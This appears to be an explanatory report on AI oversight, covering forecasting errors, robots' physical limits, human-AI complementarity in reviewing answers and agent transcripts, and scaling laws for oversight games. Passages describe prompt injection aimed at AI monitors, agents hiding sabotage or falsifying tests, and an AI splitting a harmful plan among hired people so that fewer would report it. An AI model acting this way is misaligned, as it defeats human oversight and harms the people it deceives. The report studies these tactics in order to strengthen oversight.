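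More capable models detected the accelerating growth and raised their worst-case estimates too far. Scores on yes-or-no questions can hide this error. Suppose two models both give a 95% chance that cases will exceed 1,000, but one gives a 10% chance of more than 10,000 cases and the other gives a 10% chance of more than 100,000. If there turn out to be 2,000 cases, both get the same score on whether cases exceed 1,000, although the second model's upper estimate was much further off. ForecastBench, on which AI has roughly matched superforecasters, relies on yes-or-no questions and could miss this weakness.

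Merrill and colleagues found the same pattern in real data on COVID-19, house prices and hyperinflation, but they had chosen periods in which the trend broke. Their measles data is better evidence, because it covers 35 seasons regardless of severity. More capable models made better forecasts two weeks ahead and worse ones 20 weeks ahead. Telling the models that the numbers described a communicable disease removed most of the 20-week effect.

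Relevant knowledge didn't always improve the forecasts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could end Brazil's hyperinflation in the late 1980s, but it extrapolated the trend anyway and gave a central forecast about seven million times too high. These comparisons are all between models, so they don't show that people would do better, and people often underestimate accelerating growth. An overseer could still use the result by asking a separate reviewer what might stop the trend before accepting a model's forecast.

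### Which effects have lasted

Hindsight neglect has largely disappeared, and prompts or training have reduced several of the other effects. McKenzie and colleagues expected one problem from the contest to persist: models obey instructions hidden in text they are only supposed to process. In the prize task, a model had to capitalise sentences without following any commands in them, such as one to list the Seven Dwarves. Models first improved with size, then got worse as they became better at following instructions. The task was also one of the four on which PaLM's performance kept declining.

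*The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) found a similar decline in Qwen3, a much newer family of open models. When the models answered without reasoning first, larger ones were worse at ignoring stray instructions in reference text. Reasoning made models of up to about 32 billion parameters even worse at this, but helped some larger ones. This evidence comes from only one family. McKenzie and colleagues suggested that developers could reduce the problem by training models to distinguish instructions from other text.

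This is the most important of these effects for oversight, because an AI monitor has to read text written by the agent it is checking. If the agent writes "mark this session as safe" in its log, the monitor might follow that instruction, whereas a human reviewer who noticed the line would have good reason to investigate.

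## Physical tasks

Robot developers lack data even for everyday actions. People have written about almost everything they do, but hardly anyone has recorded the forces their fingers apply when they tie a bag. The shortage helps explain Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that it is easier to make a computer play expert chess than to give it the perception and movement of a small child.

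### Why physical skill has lagged

Developers have to produce most of the data for training robots themselves. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the test's creator says they usually have someone operate the robot by remote control, repeating a task hundreds of times, and then train a model on the recordings.

Physical trials are also slow. DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026) describes AI Scientists' Last Exam, in which seven language models proposed experiments and automated equipment in two laboratories carried them out. The 4,079 experiments took 46,626 minutes of machine time, or about 11 minutes each. Automated code tests are far quicker, and a failed attempt uses up no chemicals.

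Small errors matter when a robot handles objects. For example, a robot that holds a light bulb at a slightly wrong angle will jam the thread. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists Google DeepMind's own results for Gemini Robotics 2, a model released in July 2026 that controlled a humanoid robot called Apollo with two kinds of hand.

| Task | Hands | Success rate |
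|---|---|---|
| Unscrewing a bulb | SharpaWave | 92% |
| Picking up from a shelf | Inspire | 76.3% |
| Picking up from a table | Inspire | 68.4% |
| Picking up from the floor | Inspire | 45.7% |
| Tying a trash bag | SharpaWave | 44% |
| Ziplock task | SharpaWave | 40% |
| Screwing in a bulb | SharpaWave | 36% |
| Dustpan task | SharpaWave | 32% |

The robot was far better at unscrewing a bulb than at screwing one in, probably because only the second task requires lining up the thread.

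Many physical jobs also need very high reliability. Someone who gets a bad answer from a chatbot can ask again, but a robot that drops a glass can't undo it. Errors also add up. A robot that handles 120 parts an hour and fails on 4% of them will fail about five times an hour, so a worker would have to step in about every 12 minutes.

### Robots in late 2026

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's next model on 10 November. *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (Gasgoo, 2026) describes a trial at two Mercedes-Benz plants, in Hungary and Germany. Apptronik's Apollo 2 robots picked up loose metal brackets and placed them in designated containers. One AI model kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the robots' arms and hands. The robots succeeded 96% of the time.

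*谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Apptronik's chief executive as saying that performance dropped little when the robots moved to the real production line. But the companies did not disclose the number of attempts, the length of the trial, or the speed of the line. If the robots succeeded in 48 of 50 attempts, their true success rate could be anywhere from about 87% to 99%. With 5,000 attempts at the same observed rate, the margin would be about half a percentage point either way.

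The meaning of the 96% figure also depends on what counts as a success. If it applies to each bracket, a robot would fill a ten-bracket container without a mistake only 66% of the time (0.96¹⁰). Brackets are rigid, so the trial provides little evidence about cables or fabric. Google DeepMind did test the model on more than 200 other tasks, including tying a bow on a gift box and pipetting liquids. 宋 reports that success rates rose by up to 100% on some of them. If that means they doubled, the success rate on a task like screwing in a bulb could have risen from 36% to 72% at best.

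Developers can also put a general-purpose language model in charge of a robot, but its success depends heavily on how they connect the two. Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly. They could complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a controller already trained to move the robot. Even the leading models could not control a humanoid without such a controller, so a good result may owe as much to the controller as to the language model. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on connecting AI agents to robots, points out that the agents also take a long time between commands and may be less reliable than established robotic systems where safety is critical.

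### How performance grows with data

More demonstrations can make up for missing sensors. The creator of the humanoid test expected robots to need force sensors to insert a key or spread peanut butter. The company Physical Intelligence got robots to do both with cameras alone, apparently by training on more demonstrations, and the creator admitted to having "wildly underestimated what's possible".

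In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), Lin, Hu and colleagues found that robots' performance in unfamiliar settings followed roughly a power law in the number of environments and objects in the training data. This variety mattered more than the number of demonstrations, since adding more made little difference once there were enough for each object or environment. In one afternoon, four people collected enough data for robots to reach about 90% success on two tasks in new environments.

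Getting from 90% to the reliability a factory needs could be much harder. If failures follow a power law,

failure rate = c × N^(−k)

where N is the amount of varied data, c is a constant and k sets how quickly failures fall. Suppose a developer wants to cut failures from 4% to 0.04%, a hundredfold reduction. If k is 1, that takes 100 times as much data. If k is 0.5, it takes 10,000 times as much. Both values of k are invented, but they show how a robot could improve quickly in demonstrations and still take years to become dependable. Self-driving cars followed a similar path.

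Developers have ways to get more data without hiring more people to operate robots. Google DeepMind uses its Gemini 4 Argon model to generate simulated training data from real scenes and to analyse failures. The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that the July model could adapt to a new robot within a few hours. This suggests that data from one machine can help train others. Robots in paid work could also record their own attempts. We can't tell from this whether robotics has a gap in level or a gap in rate compared with coding, because that would take repeated tests of successive models on the same physical tasks.

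### Laboratory work

A biologist needs steady hands, but must also read results and decide what to do next. AI is improving fast at reading results. *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, introduces a test of 100 routine tasks that use raw data from experiments with biological samples. DeepTech reports that GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the available points, up from 43.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It still made basic errors. When counting bacterial colonies, it missed some and counted empty spots as colonies, which made its total about 12% too high. The test involves no physical work, so it measures how well AI could assist a biologist, not whether it could replace one at the bench.

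Choosing the next experiment seems harder. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave agents the records a laboratory had at 20 real decision points and asked them what the laboratory should do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they needed. But Reilly and colleagues based the criteria on what the laboratory decided, so an agent could lose points for proposing a good alternative.

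Real equipment adds difficulties that a simulation can miss. In AI Scientists' Last Exam, models proposed recipes for mixing liquids to match a target, usually with 12 attempts. GPT-5.5 scored 90.74 out of 100 in simulation and 16.46 on real equipment. In the hardest recipe task, none of 54 runs met the target. Some of the drop comes from noise in the equipment, which would lower a chemist's score too. The scores also compare models with a target rather than with people.

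The organisers also secretly introduced a pipetting error partway through some runs. The models got back to the target in 12 of 20 cases. Claude retested an old recipe and correctly concluded that something had changed, but kept combining data from before and after the change until the last round. Kimi also noticed the discrepancy but dismissed it as noise. A technician beside the machine might have spotted the error by eye, for example by seeing a drip.

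AI could also close part of the physical gap by telling people what to do. The organisation Active Site tested this in 2025 with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks they worked on tasks modelled on recovering a virus from genetic material, using either AI models or only the internet. Success rates in the two groups did not differ significantly.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans used the participants' notebooks and conversations to trace part of that result to bad planning, rather than to a lack of laboratory skill that only practice could provide. On one task, 56 people in the AI group appeared to have chosen the right materials, but only 29 went on to use a plan that could have worked. Twelve succeeded, which is 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29, so many failures that had looked like clumsiness were due to bad planning.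 The people who planned correctly may also have been better in the laboratory, in which case 41% overstates how well the others would have done with a workable plan.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the novices. A new trial might therefore find a larger benefit even if its participants had no more manual skill than those novices.

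AI advice had already worked better with trained scientists. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-5 proposed changes to a standard method of copying DNA, and scientists carried them out and returned the results. The final version was 79 times as efficient as the original. In a separate comparison, a robot and human scientists each tested one of GPT-5's methods against the standard one. GPT-5's method improved results 2.13-fold for the robot and 2.39-fold for the scientists, but the robot produced only about a tenth as many colonies. A laboratory could already use such a robot to rank methods but would still rely on people for good yields.

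### What a physical gap limits

People still control the power switches, the buildings that house AI systems and the factories that make chips. Cutting the power to a building stops a model on the machines there, but someone has to decide to do it in time, and any copies elsewhere would keep running. Being able to cut the power would matter most if an AI system had disabled the software controls, such as OpenAI's central switch. Control of the chip supply can limit how many copies of a model run next year, but it doesn't stop the ones running today.

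AI systems also depend on people for maintenance. If nobody repaired power lines or replaced failed servers, the systems would eventually stop. An AI system that planned far ahead would therefore have a reason not to harm the people who keep it running. This protection would weaken as robots learned to do repairs, and it would not stop a system from causing harm by mistake.

Much of what overseers worry about needs no physical skill. A coding agent can insert a security hole, falsify a test result or copy a model's weights to another computer. AI systems can also get some physical work done online. OpenAI connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks, and DeepTech reports that the model tested more than 36,000 recipes for making proteins there. *Robot-Use Agents* suggests that AI agents may soon be able to operate any robot with an internet connection.

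For the remaining physical tasks, an AI agent could pay people or persuade them to help. Anthropic's AI shopkeeper has already tried to hire someone, and in text conversations AI is already more persuasive than experts. Someone hired online to collect a parcel might not know what they were doing or why, unlike the scientists who worked with GPT-5.

A harmful plan is still riskier for an AI system if it needs human help, because any helper might report it. Suppose a plan needs ten people, and each has a 10% chance of becoming suspicious and reporting it. If their decisions are independent, the chance that nobody reports the plan is 35% (0.9¹⁰). But if the AI divides the work so that each task looks innocent, and the chance of a report falls to 1% per person, that figure rises to 90%. To preserve this protection, companies that sell laboratory services or delivery work would have to check who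 is placing an order and what it is for.

### What physical access lets an overseer see

Limiting what an AI system can do doesn't necessarily help its overseer see what it is doing. A locked server room may stop an agent from connecting a new machine, but neither the lock nor physical access to the computer running the model helps a reviewer find a security hole in the agent's code.

Physical access helps an overseer when the question is about something outside the computer. An inspector can count the chips in a data centre and compare the number with the company's declaration. At the water company whose AI system has recommended ending routine inspections, someone can dig up a pipe. In both cases the overseer gets evidence that didn't pass through the AI system.

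A small number of such checks can detect even infrequent false reports. If the water company's AI reports 5% of the company's corroded pipes as sound, digging up 60 randomly chosen corroded pipes would expose at least one false report about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). But nobody knows in advance which pipes are corroded. If one pipe in ten is, the company would have to dig up about 600 pipes to find 60. It would also have to choose them without the AI's help, or the AI could steer the inspectors towards pipes it had reported correctly.

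This use of physical access requires the inspector to be independent of the system under inspection, even if robots are better than people at digging. If the company replaced its crew with robots run by the same AI, they might dig faster and more carefully, but the company would lose its separate source of evidence. Robots running a different company's model could restore some of that independence. So could a small human crew that reports directly to the manager, as long as it digs up the pipes it signs off.

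## Whether adding human judgment improves oversight

Most overseers read an AI system's answers, logs or code and can't check its claims by physical inspection. Their judgment helps only if it catches mistakes that an AI reviewer would miss. Several teams have measured how often this happens by having people and AI judge the same items.

### Fact-checking

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Rishub Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the complementarity argument on 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini models had given to users. Careful human raters had already labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker ran 50 times on each sentence, and each time it split the sentence into claims, searched the web, quoted evidence and gave a verdict. Its answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict. Separately,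 475 people recruited online checked the sentences without AI help.

The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences, and the majority vote of the human raters about 80.6%. Jain and colleagues then kept the AI's verdict wherever its confidence was above 62% and used the human majority for the other 280 sentences. On those 280, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. The gain was

(280 / 1,918) × (71.3 − 60.5) = 1.6 points

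which raised accuracy to 89.3%. This may be slightly flattering, because the 62% cut-off came from the same sentences that measured the gain.

In the next round, raters saw different parts of the AI's work on the low-confidence sentences. Only showing them the search results and quoted evidence, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, significantly raised their overall accuracy. When the AI's verdict was right, these raters scored 79.3%, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When it was wrong, they did no worse than unaided raters, scoring 64.0% against 61.5%. Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict scored even higher when the AI was right (86%), but significantly lower than unaided raters when it was wrong.

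A quotation could be useful even when the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from it, and raters who saw only the evidence had to reach their own conclusion.

Routing the low-confidence sentences to raters with evidence brought overall accuracy to 91.3%. Practice may explain part of this result, since people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, unaided raters' accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing raters everything, including the verdict and the AI's confidence, now made them less accurate than giving them no help. Routing still gave a combined accuracy of 90.3%.

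### Why routing gained so little on other tasks

Fact-checking suits human raters unusually well because anyone can search the web. Xu and colleagues tried the same approach on 1,886 items from nine sources, including graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles, long stories, and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. More than 420 people took part, and GPT-5-mini answered each item 20 times. Xu and colleagues dropped one source because GPT-5-mini scored 98.3% on it, which left people almost nothing to correct. They tuned the routing rules on 40% of the remaining items and tested them on the other 952.

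The AI alone scored 68.9%, the human majority 49.9%, and the best combination 69.3%. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items. If that share holds for the test items, the other combinations follow by subtraction:

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 41.0% | 8.9% | 49.9% |
| People wrong | 27.9% | 22.2% | 50.1% |
| Total | 68.9% | 31.1% | 100% |

A perfect router would pick the right answer whenever either side had it, and would score 68.9 + 8.9 = 77.8%. The actual gain was 0.4 points, about a twentieth of the possible 8.9. That is roughly four items out of 952, far too few to distinguish from chance.

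The table also shows why routing is risky. Switching to the human answer would introduce an error on about three items for every one where it would fix an error. A router therefore has to find the items on which people do better than the AI. The AI's confidence is a poor guide to these, because low confidence suggests that the AI may be wrong, but people may find the same item just as hard. On the items where GPT-5-mini was least confident, it scored 37.7% and the human majority 35.2%. In the fact-checking study, by contrast, people led by almost 11 points on the low-confidence sentences. Without such a lead, the best rule was to keep the AI's answer nearly always, and the routers did so on 93% to 99% of items.

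A follow-up in October 2026 found a larger potential gain from adding human judgment, but no better way to achieve it. Shi and colleagues collected judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 items related to safety, such as whether an agent's plan was dangerous or a model was lying. Committees of three raters scored 62.5%, and Anthropic's Sonnet model scored 65.3%. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items, so sending each item to whichever would judge it correctly would have raised the score to 78.0%. The potential gain was large partly because Shi and colleagues had looked for tasks on which AI scored below 70%.

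The researchers tested routing in 260 combinations of task, model, type of human help and confidence measure. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, routing scored an average of 0.3 points lower than using the better of the two sources on each task.

The same data suggest that human reviewers' errors are not independent of the model's. If the committees and Sonnet had erred independently, both would have been wrong on about 13% of items (0.375 × 0.347), but both were wrong on 22%. A human reviewer therefore adds less protection than multiplying the error rates implies. A second AI model adds even less. The errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 for people and a model. On the items used for that comparison, perfect routing between the two models would have reached only 74.9% accuracy, while perfect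 routing between people and either model would have reached at least 78%.

### When help makes people repeat the AI's mistakes

If routing can't find the cases where people are better, AI help might make people better on more of them. Xu and colleagues showed raters GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to the low-confidence items, with a short explanation of each. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's own 37.7%. Most of the improvement came on items that the AI had answered correctly:

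| Individual raters | AI's answer right | AI's answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Without help | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| With the AI's top two answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |

The rise on items the AI got wrong was not statistically significant. Raters adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. They had mostly learned to agree with the AI, which is of little use to a developer who already has its answer.

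Shi and colleagues found a larger problem when they showed raters three candidate answers in random order and hid the model's confidence to discourage raters from deferring to it. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%. But on items Sonnet got wrong, the committees' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. At that rate, people would be right and Sonnet wrong on about 7% of items instead of 12.7%, and even a perfect router could reach only about 72% accuracy. On detailed plans that were unsafe, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2%.

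Some of this drop arose because, on two factual tasks, Sonnet could search the web when it answered alone but not when it assisted raters. The raters therefore received worse advice than the comparison implies. Shi and colleagues also caution that the help may not have caused the differences between the groups of raters.

Better explanations may not solve the problem. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. They followed good advice or overrode bad advice in 61.8% of cases when they saw only the advice, and in 66.9% when they also saw explanations and a more detailed breakdown. Both scores are below the 75% they would have reached by always following the AI. The score rose because participants became more willing to follow the AI, and they were no better at telling good advice from bad.

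A developer who tracks only the overall accuracy of assisted reviewers could therefore mistake growing deference to the AI for better oversight. The share of the AI's errors that reviewers correct is more informative, but measuring it requires test cases with known answers.

### Detecting deception

Judging the transcripts in Xu and colleagues' study is the task closest to an overseer's job. Raters read a conversation or an agent's log and decided whether the AI's behaviour was suspicious. In Hidden Agenda, an AI tutor tries to get a user to do something unsafe, such as clicking a strange link. In SHADE-Arena, an agent completes an ordinary office task while secretly carrying out a harmful one. In Web of Lies, an assistant argues for false answers. The last column gives the share of transcripts in each set that were deceptive.

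| Transcripts | Human majority | GPT-5-mini | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Agenda | 83.3% | 81.7% | 64% |
| SHADE-Arena | 42.2% | 57.8% | 67% |
| Web of Lies | 73.3% | 81.7% | 67% |

People beat AI on Hidden Agenda by only one transcript out of 60. On SHADE-Arena, calling every transcript suspicious would have scored about 67%, well above both people and AI. GPT-5-mini was no more confident in its correct verdicts about deception than in its wrong ones, so no confidence threshold could have identified which transcripts needed a human reader.

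People and AI did make different kinds of errors. In Hidden Agenda, people noticed when a tutor was trying to get a researcher's email address, while the AI noticed suspicious links presented as teaching material. This suggests having people look for social manipulation and AI look for technical threats. Shi and colleagues turned such patterns into written instructions for a model that decided, from the text of each item, whether a person or an AI should judge it. Across eight sets of tasks, this method scored about one point lower on average than AI alone. It scored about five points higher than AI on a set of transcripts in which models might be lying, so it may work for some kinds of deception. But the overall result suggests that patterns from one study are a weak basis for assigning work in another.

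Xu and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini split each item into smaller questions. People answered the ones it was unsure about, and GPT-5-mini combined the answers. This helped with questions that required looking up several facts, but the final answer was wrong on all 17 deception transcripts in the low-confidence test. In one, a tutor had tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini produced ten questions about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away, but none about the tutor's motives, and people who only answered its questions couldn't correct that omission.

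The raters in these studies were online workers without specialist training, and GPT-5-mini was not the strongest model available. A security engineer might have caught much more of the sabotage in SHADE-Arena, but a stronger model would probably have left fewer errors to catch. These changes would move the 8.9% in opposite directions, so it can't be used to estimate what expert staff at an AI company would add to a leading model.

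### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

Before these studies, the most encouraging evidence came from a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than the model alone or people without it. Bowman and colleagues suggested that participants had succeeded partly by cross-examining the model. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the transcripts and found instead that, on factual questions, participants did best when they sent the model no messages, and their odds of a correct answer fell by about 7% with each additional turn.

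Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants followed a simple strategy of answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answer to the rest. If a person knows the answers to a share k of the questions, and the model is right on a share m of every kind of question, this strategy scores

m + k(1 − m)

If the person can answer 30% of the questions (k) and the model gets 70% right (m), the pair scores 79%, nine points above the model and far above the person. But no one has evaluated the model's reasoning, and every error it makes on the questions the person can't answer gets through. If the model improves to 95%, the person adds only 1.5 points, and if people start using it for harder questions, k falls as well.

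The transcripts don't prove that people used this strategy, since harder questions could lead to both longer conversations and more wrong answers. The pattern was also absent from questions about long stories that participants had no time to read. They could hardly have known those answers already, so the gains there need another explanation.

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment on questions few participants could answer unaided. They hired 106 freelancers to judge 48 two-choice questions on surgery, contract law, evidence law and the constructed language Lojban. Each participant saw an answer from a version of GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received the model's suggestions on what to look up.

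GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly. After about 16 hours of research each, participants averaged 74% without the suggestions and 73% with them, so they would have done slightly better by accepting all of GPT-4's answers. Research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. When they found nothing to contradict an answer, many took that as a sign that it was correct.

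The online raters in the fact-checking study, who benefited from evidence without a verdict, had not already chosen an answer when they began reading. That may be why the evidence helped them, but the topics were also much easier. Few people can settle a question about surgery in 20 minutes, and an expert might have done far better.

### More output than people can review

Human checking takes a lot of time even when it works. In the first round of the fact-checking study, each sentence received about 5.5 ratings, and raters completed about 25 ratings an hour. Checking the 280 low-confidence sentences therefore took about 61 hours. It produced about 30 more correct verdicts than the AI alone, or about one for every two hours of human work. A developer could do that much checking for a small set of important test results, but not for every answer from a deployed model.

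Software companies already face this shortage. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had set out to double its output with AI. By April 2026, the number of pull requests (proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before accepting) had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times.

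The company responded mainly by automating reviews. The share of pull requests that an AI reviewer examined rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Applied to every 100 pull requests at the start, these figures give roughly the following change:

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
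|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| With a human review | 89 | 211 |
| With a written human comment | 39 | 65 |
| With no human review | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed and commented on more code than before. Each reviewer commented on about as many changes as in 2025 and handled most of the extra work by approving changes without comment. The amount of code that no person had reviewed grew about ninefold.

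He and colleagues found no sign that quality suffered. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly, and AI-written changes weren't followed by unusually many bug fixes. Perhaps much of the earlier human review had caught little, or the AI reviewers were good enough to replace it. But developers reverse or fix code only after somebody notices a problem, so a security hole that an agent had hidden well wouldn't affect either measure. He and colleagues also warn that their data don't cover production failures or code that becomes harder to maintain. The company was an enthusiastic adopter with unlimited AI budgets, so other companies may see smaller effects.

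Public code shows a milder version of the trend. Bodkin and colleagues examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use, a rate that held steady from early 2024. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few very productive contributors may account for it. People reviewed fewer than 30% of pull requests from contributors Bodkin and colleagues call "fleet operators", who appear to rely most on automation, down from about 50% for comparable contributors in early 2024.

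The reviews that people still do are also becoming less independent of AI. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers and found that 79% used AI to understand pull requests or guide their reviews. A quarter used it to decide which changes within a pull request to focus on. Most said they checked whether the AI's comments were valid, but that catches only false alarms. If the AI misses a dangerous change, it may also steer the reviewer away from it.

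He and his colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, and decide in advance which changes can go ahead without human review. A company could also set aside a random sample of changes for reviewers to examine before they see any AI summary. If it planted known faults in the sample, it could measure how many its reviewers find and how many of those the AI reviewer had missed.

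## How long a human advantage could last

A company can plant faults in its code to measure how many its reviewers catch today, but the result may change with the next model. How long people stay useful depends partly on whether a more capable model is also better at getting past its overseer, and partly on how quickly models improve at the tasks where they still lag behind people.

### Skill at oversight as models get stronger

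In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had AI models play games in which one model oversees another that is trying to get past it. No people took part, but the results bear on human overseers, whose general ability stays much the same while models improve.

The study uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. The difference between two players' ratings gives each side's chance of winning:

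overseer's chance = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

Equally rated players each win half the time. An overseer rated 200 points below its opponent wins 24% of games, and one rated 400 points below wins 1 / (1 + 10), or about 9%.

Each model has a general rating, taken from the public ranking Chatbot Arena, and a separate rating for each role in each game. Engels and colleagues propose that a model's rating at a game depends on its general rating, g, as follows:

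| General rating | Rating at the game |
|---|---|
| g₁ or below | E₁ |
| Between g₁ and g₂ | E₁ + α(g − g₁) |
| g₂ or above | E₂ |

Below g₁, the model is too weak to play properly, so small improvements in general ability make no difference. Between g₁ and g₂, it gains α points at the game for each extra point of general ability. Above g₂, more general ability doesn't improve its play.

A simple counting game shows why skill can level off. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who reaches 16 can always win, because the opponent has to bring the total to between 17 and 20, and the player can then reach 21. By the same reasoning, the player should aim for 1, 6 and 11 on the way to 16. A model that has worked this out can't play any better, and the strongest models' ratings did level off.

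The pattern is less clear in the oversight games. In Mafia, villagers try to identify a hidden enemy among them. In Debate, a judge chooses between two models arguing for opposite answers. In Backdoor Code, the overseer inspects a short program in which its opponent has tried to hide a flaw. In Wargames, one model plays an AI system trying to escape from a company and another plays its monitor. The table shows how skill changed with general ability, and the overseer's estimated success rate against an opponent whose general rating is 400 points higher.

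| Game | Overseer's skill | Opponent's skill | Overseer's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Rises faster | Rises | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Rises slowly | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

Debate looks far better than the others, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time.

The success rates also assume that the developer can divide the 400 points into several steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step, and every step has to succeed. Dividing them helps only if the game favours the overseer. If each point of general ability adds one point in either role, a single 400-point step in an even game succeeds 9% of the time, while two 200-point steps both succeed only 6% of the time (0.24²). If the overseer has a 400-point head start,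 these rates rise to 50% and 58%.

The percentages are a poor guide to real systems because the opponents were following instructions to misbehave, and many of the flaws in Backdoor Code would have been obvious to a person. The shapes of the curves are more useful for judging how long a human advantage could last.

### When a plateau protects the overseer

If an opponent's skill levels off, the overseer's odds stop getting worse, but they may already be bad. Suppose no model can exceed a rating of 1,200 at hiding flaws. However capable models became, an overseer rated 1,300 would catch a model at that limit 64% of the time, and one rated 800 would catch it 9% of the time. In Wargames, stronger opponents did little better than weaker ones, yet the overseer's estimated success rate was still only 9.4%.

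Overseers can reach a ceiling too. If people can't get better at spotting flaws while models keep getting better at hiding them, each new model's flaws will be harder to catch. Better tools might raise that ceiling, which is the purpose of scalable oversight.

The lower plateau can give overseers false confidence. AI's results on a task may stay flat for years while models are below g₁, then improve quickly once they pass it. The bots in Metaculus's forecasting tournaments made no visible progress over four seasons but had almost caught up with professionals by the next contest. A flat record is better evidence of a ceiling if AI first improved and then stopped.

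Between the plateaus, how long a human lead lasts depends on α. Suppose a person is 200 points ahead of today's models at some oversight task, and models gain 150 points of general ability a year. The models would catch up in 16 months if α is 1, and in a little over five years if α is 0.25.

Engels and colleagues also work out how long control would last if one failure of oversight were permanent. If each attempt to oversee a new system fails with probability p, and an attempt comes every τ months, the chance of still being in control after t months is

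(1 − p)^(t/τ)

If a new system arrives every four months and oversight has a 10% chance of failing on each one, the chance that oversight has never failed drops to half after about 26 months. With a 1% chance of failure, that takes 23 years. A human lead that makes oversight succeed 90% of the time would therefore be enough for one system but not for a long series of them.

### How quickly a gap closes

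Researchers have Elo ratings for only a few oversight games, but METR has estimated time horizons in several fields. If AI's horizon in one field is R times shorter than in the leading field, and doubles every d months, it will reach the leading field's present level after

d × log₂(R) months

Closing a 40-fold gap takes about 5.3 doublings. Naam estimated similar gaps, 33-fold and 41-fold, between benchmarks and work inside AI companies.

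| Doubling time | Time to gain a factor of 40 |
|---|---|
| 2.1 months | 11 months |
| 3.6 months | 19 months |
| 4.9 months | 26 months |
| 12 months | 5 years 4 months |
| 20 months | 8 years 10 months |

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated a software doubling time of 3.6 months, with a 95% interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months. Because of the uncertainty about software alone, the wait at the high end of that interval is more than twice the wait at the low end.

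An error in the size of the gap changes the estimated wait much less than an error in the doubling time. If the gap were 80-fold instead of 40-fold, AI would need one more doubling to close it, which would take 3.6 months at the fast rate. If the doubling time were twice as long, the whole wait would double.

The gap also widens during the wait if the leading field is improving faster. For example, if the lagging field doubles once a year and the leading field doubles every 3.6 months, a 40-fold gap grows to about 200-fold in a year.

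An overseer needs to know when AI will be able to do a particular job, regardless of progress in other fields. If an expert takes eight hours to review a safety case and AI's horizon on that kind of review is 12 minutes, R is again 40. At the fast rate, AI would succeed at the review half the time after 19 months, but would take longer to become reliable enough to do it unsupervised.

### Whether lagging fields improve as fast

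METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared time horizons across fields, using existing results from nine benchmarks and data on Tesla's self-driving system. In mid-2025, it found horizons of 50 to more than 200 minutes for software, competition mathematics and science questions, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months.

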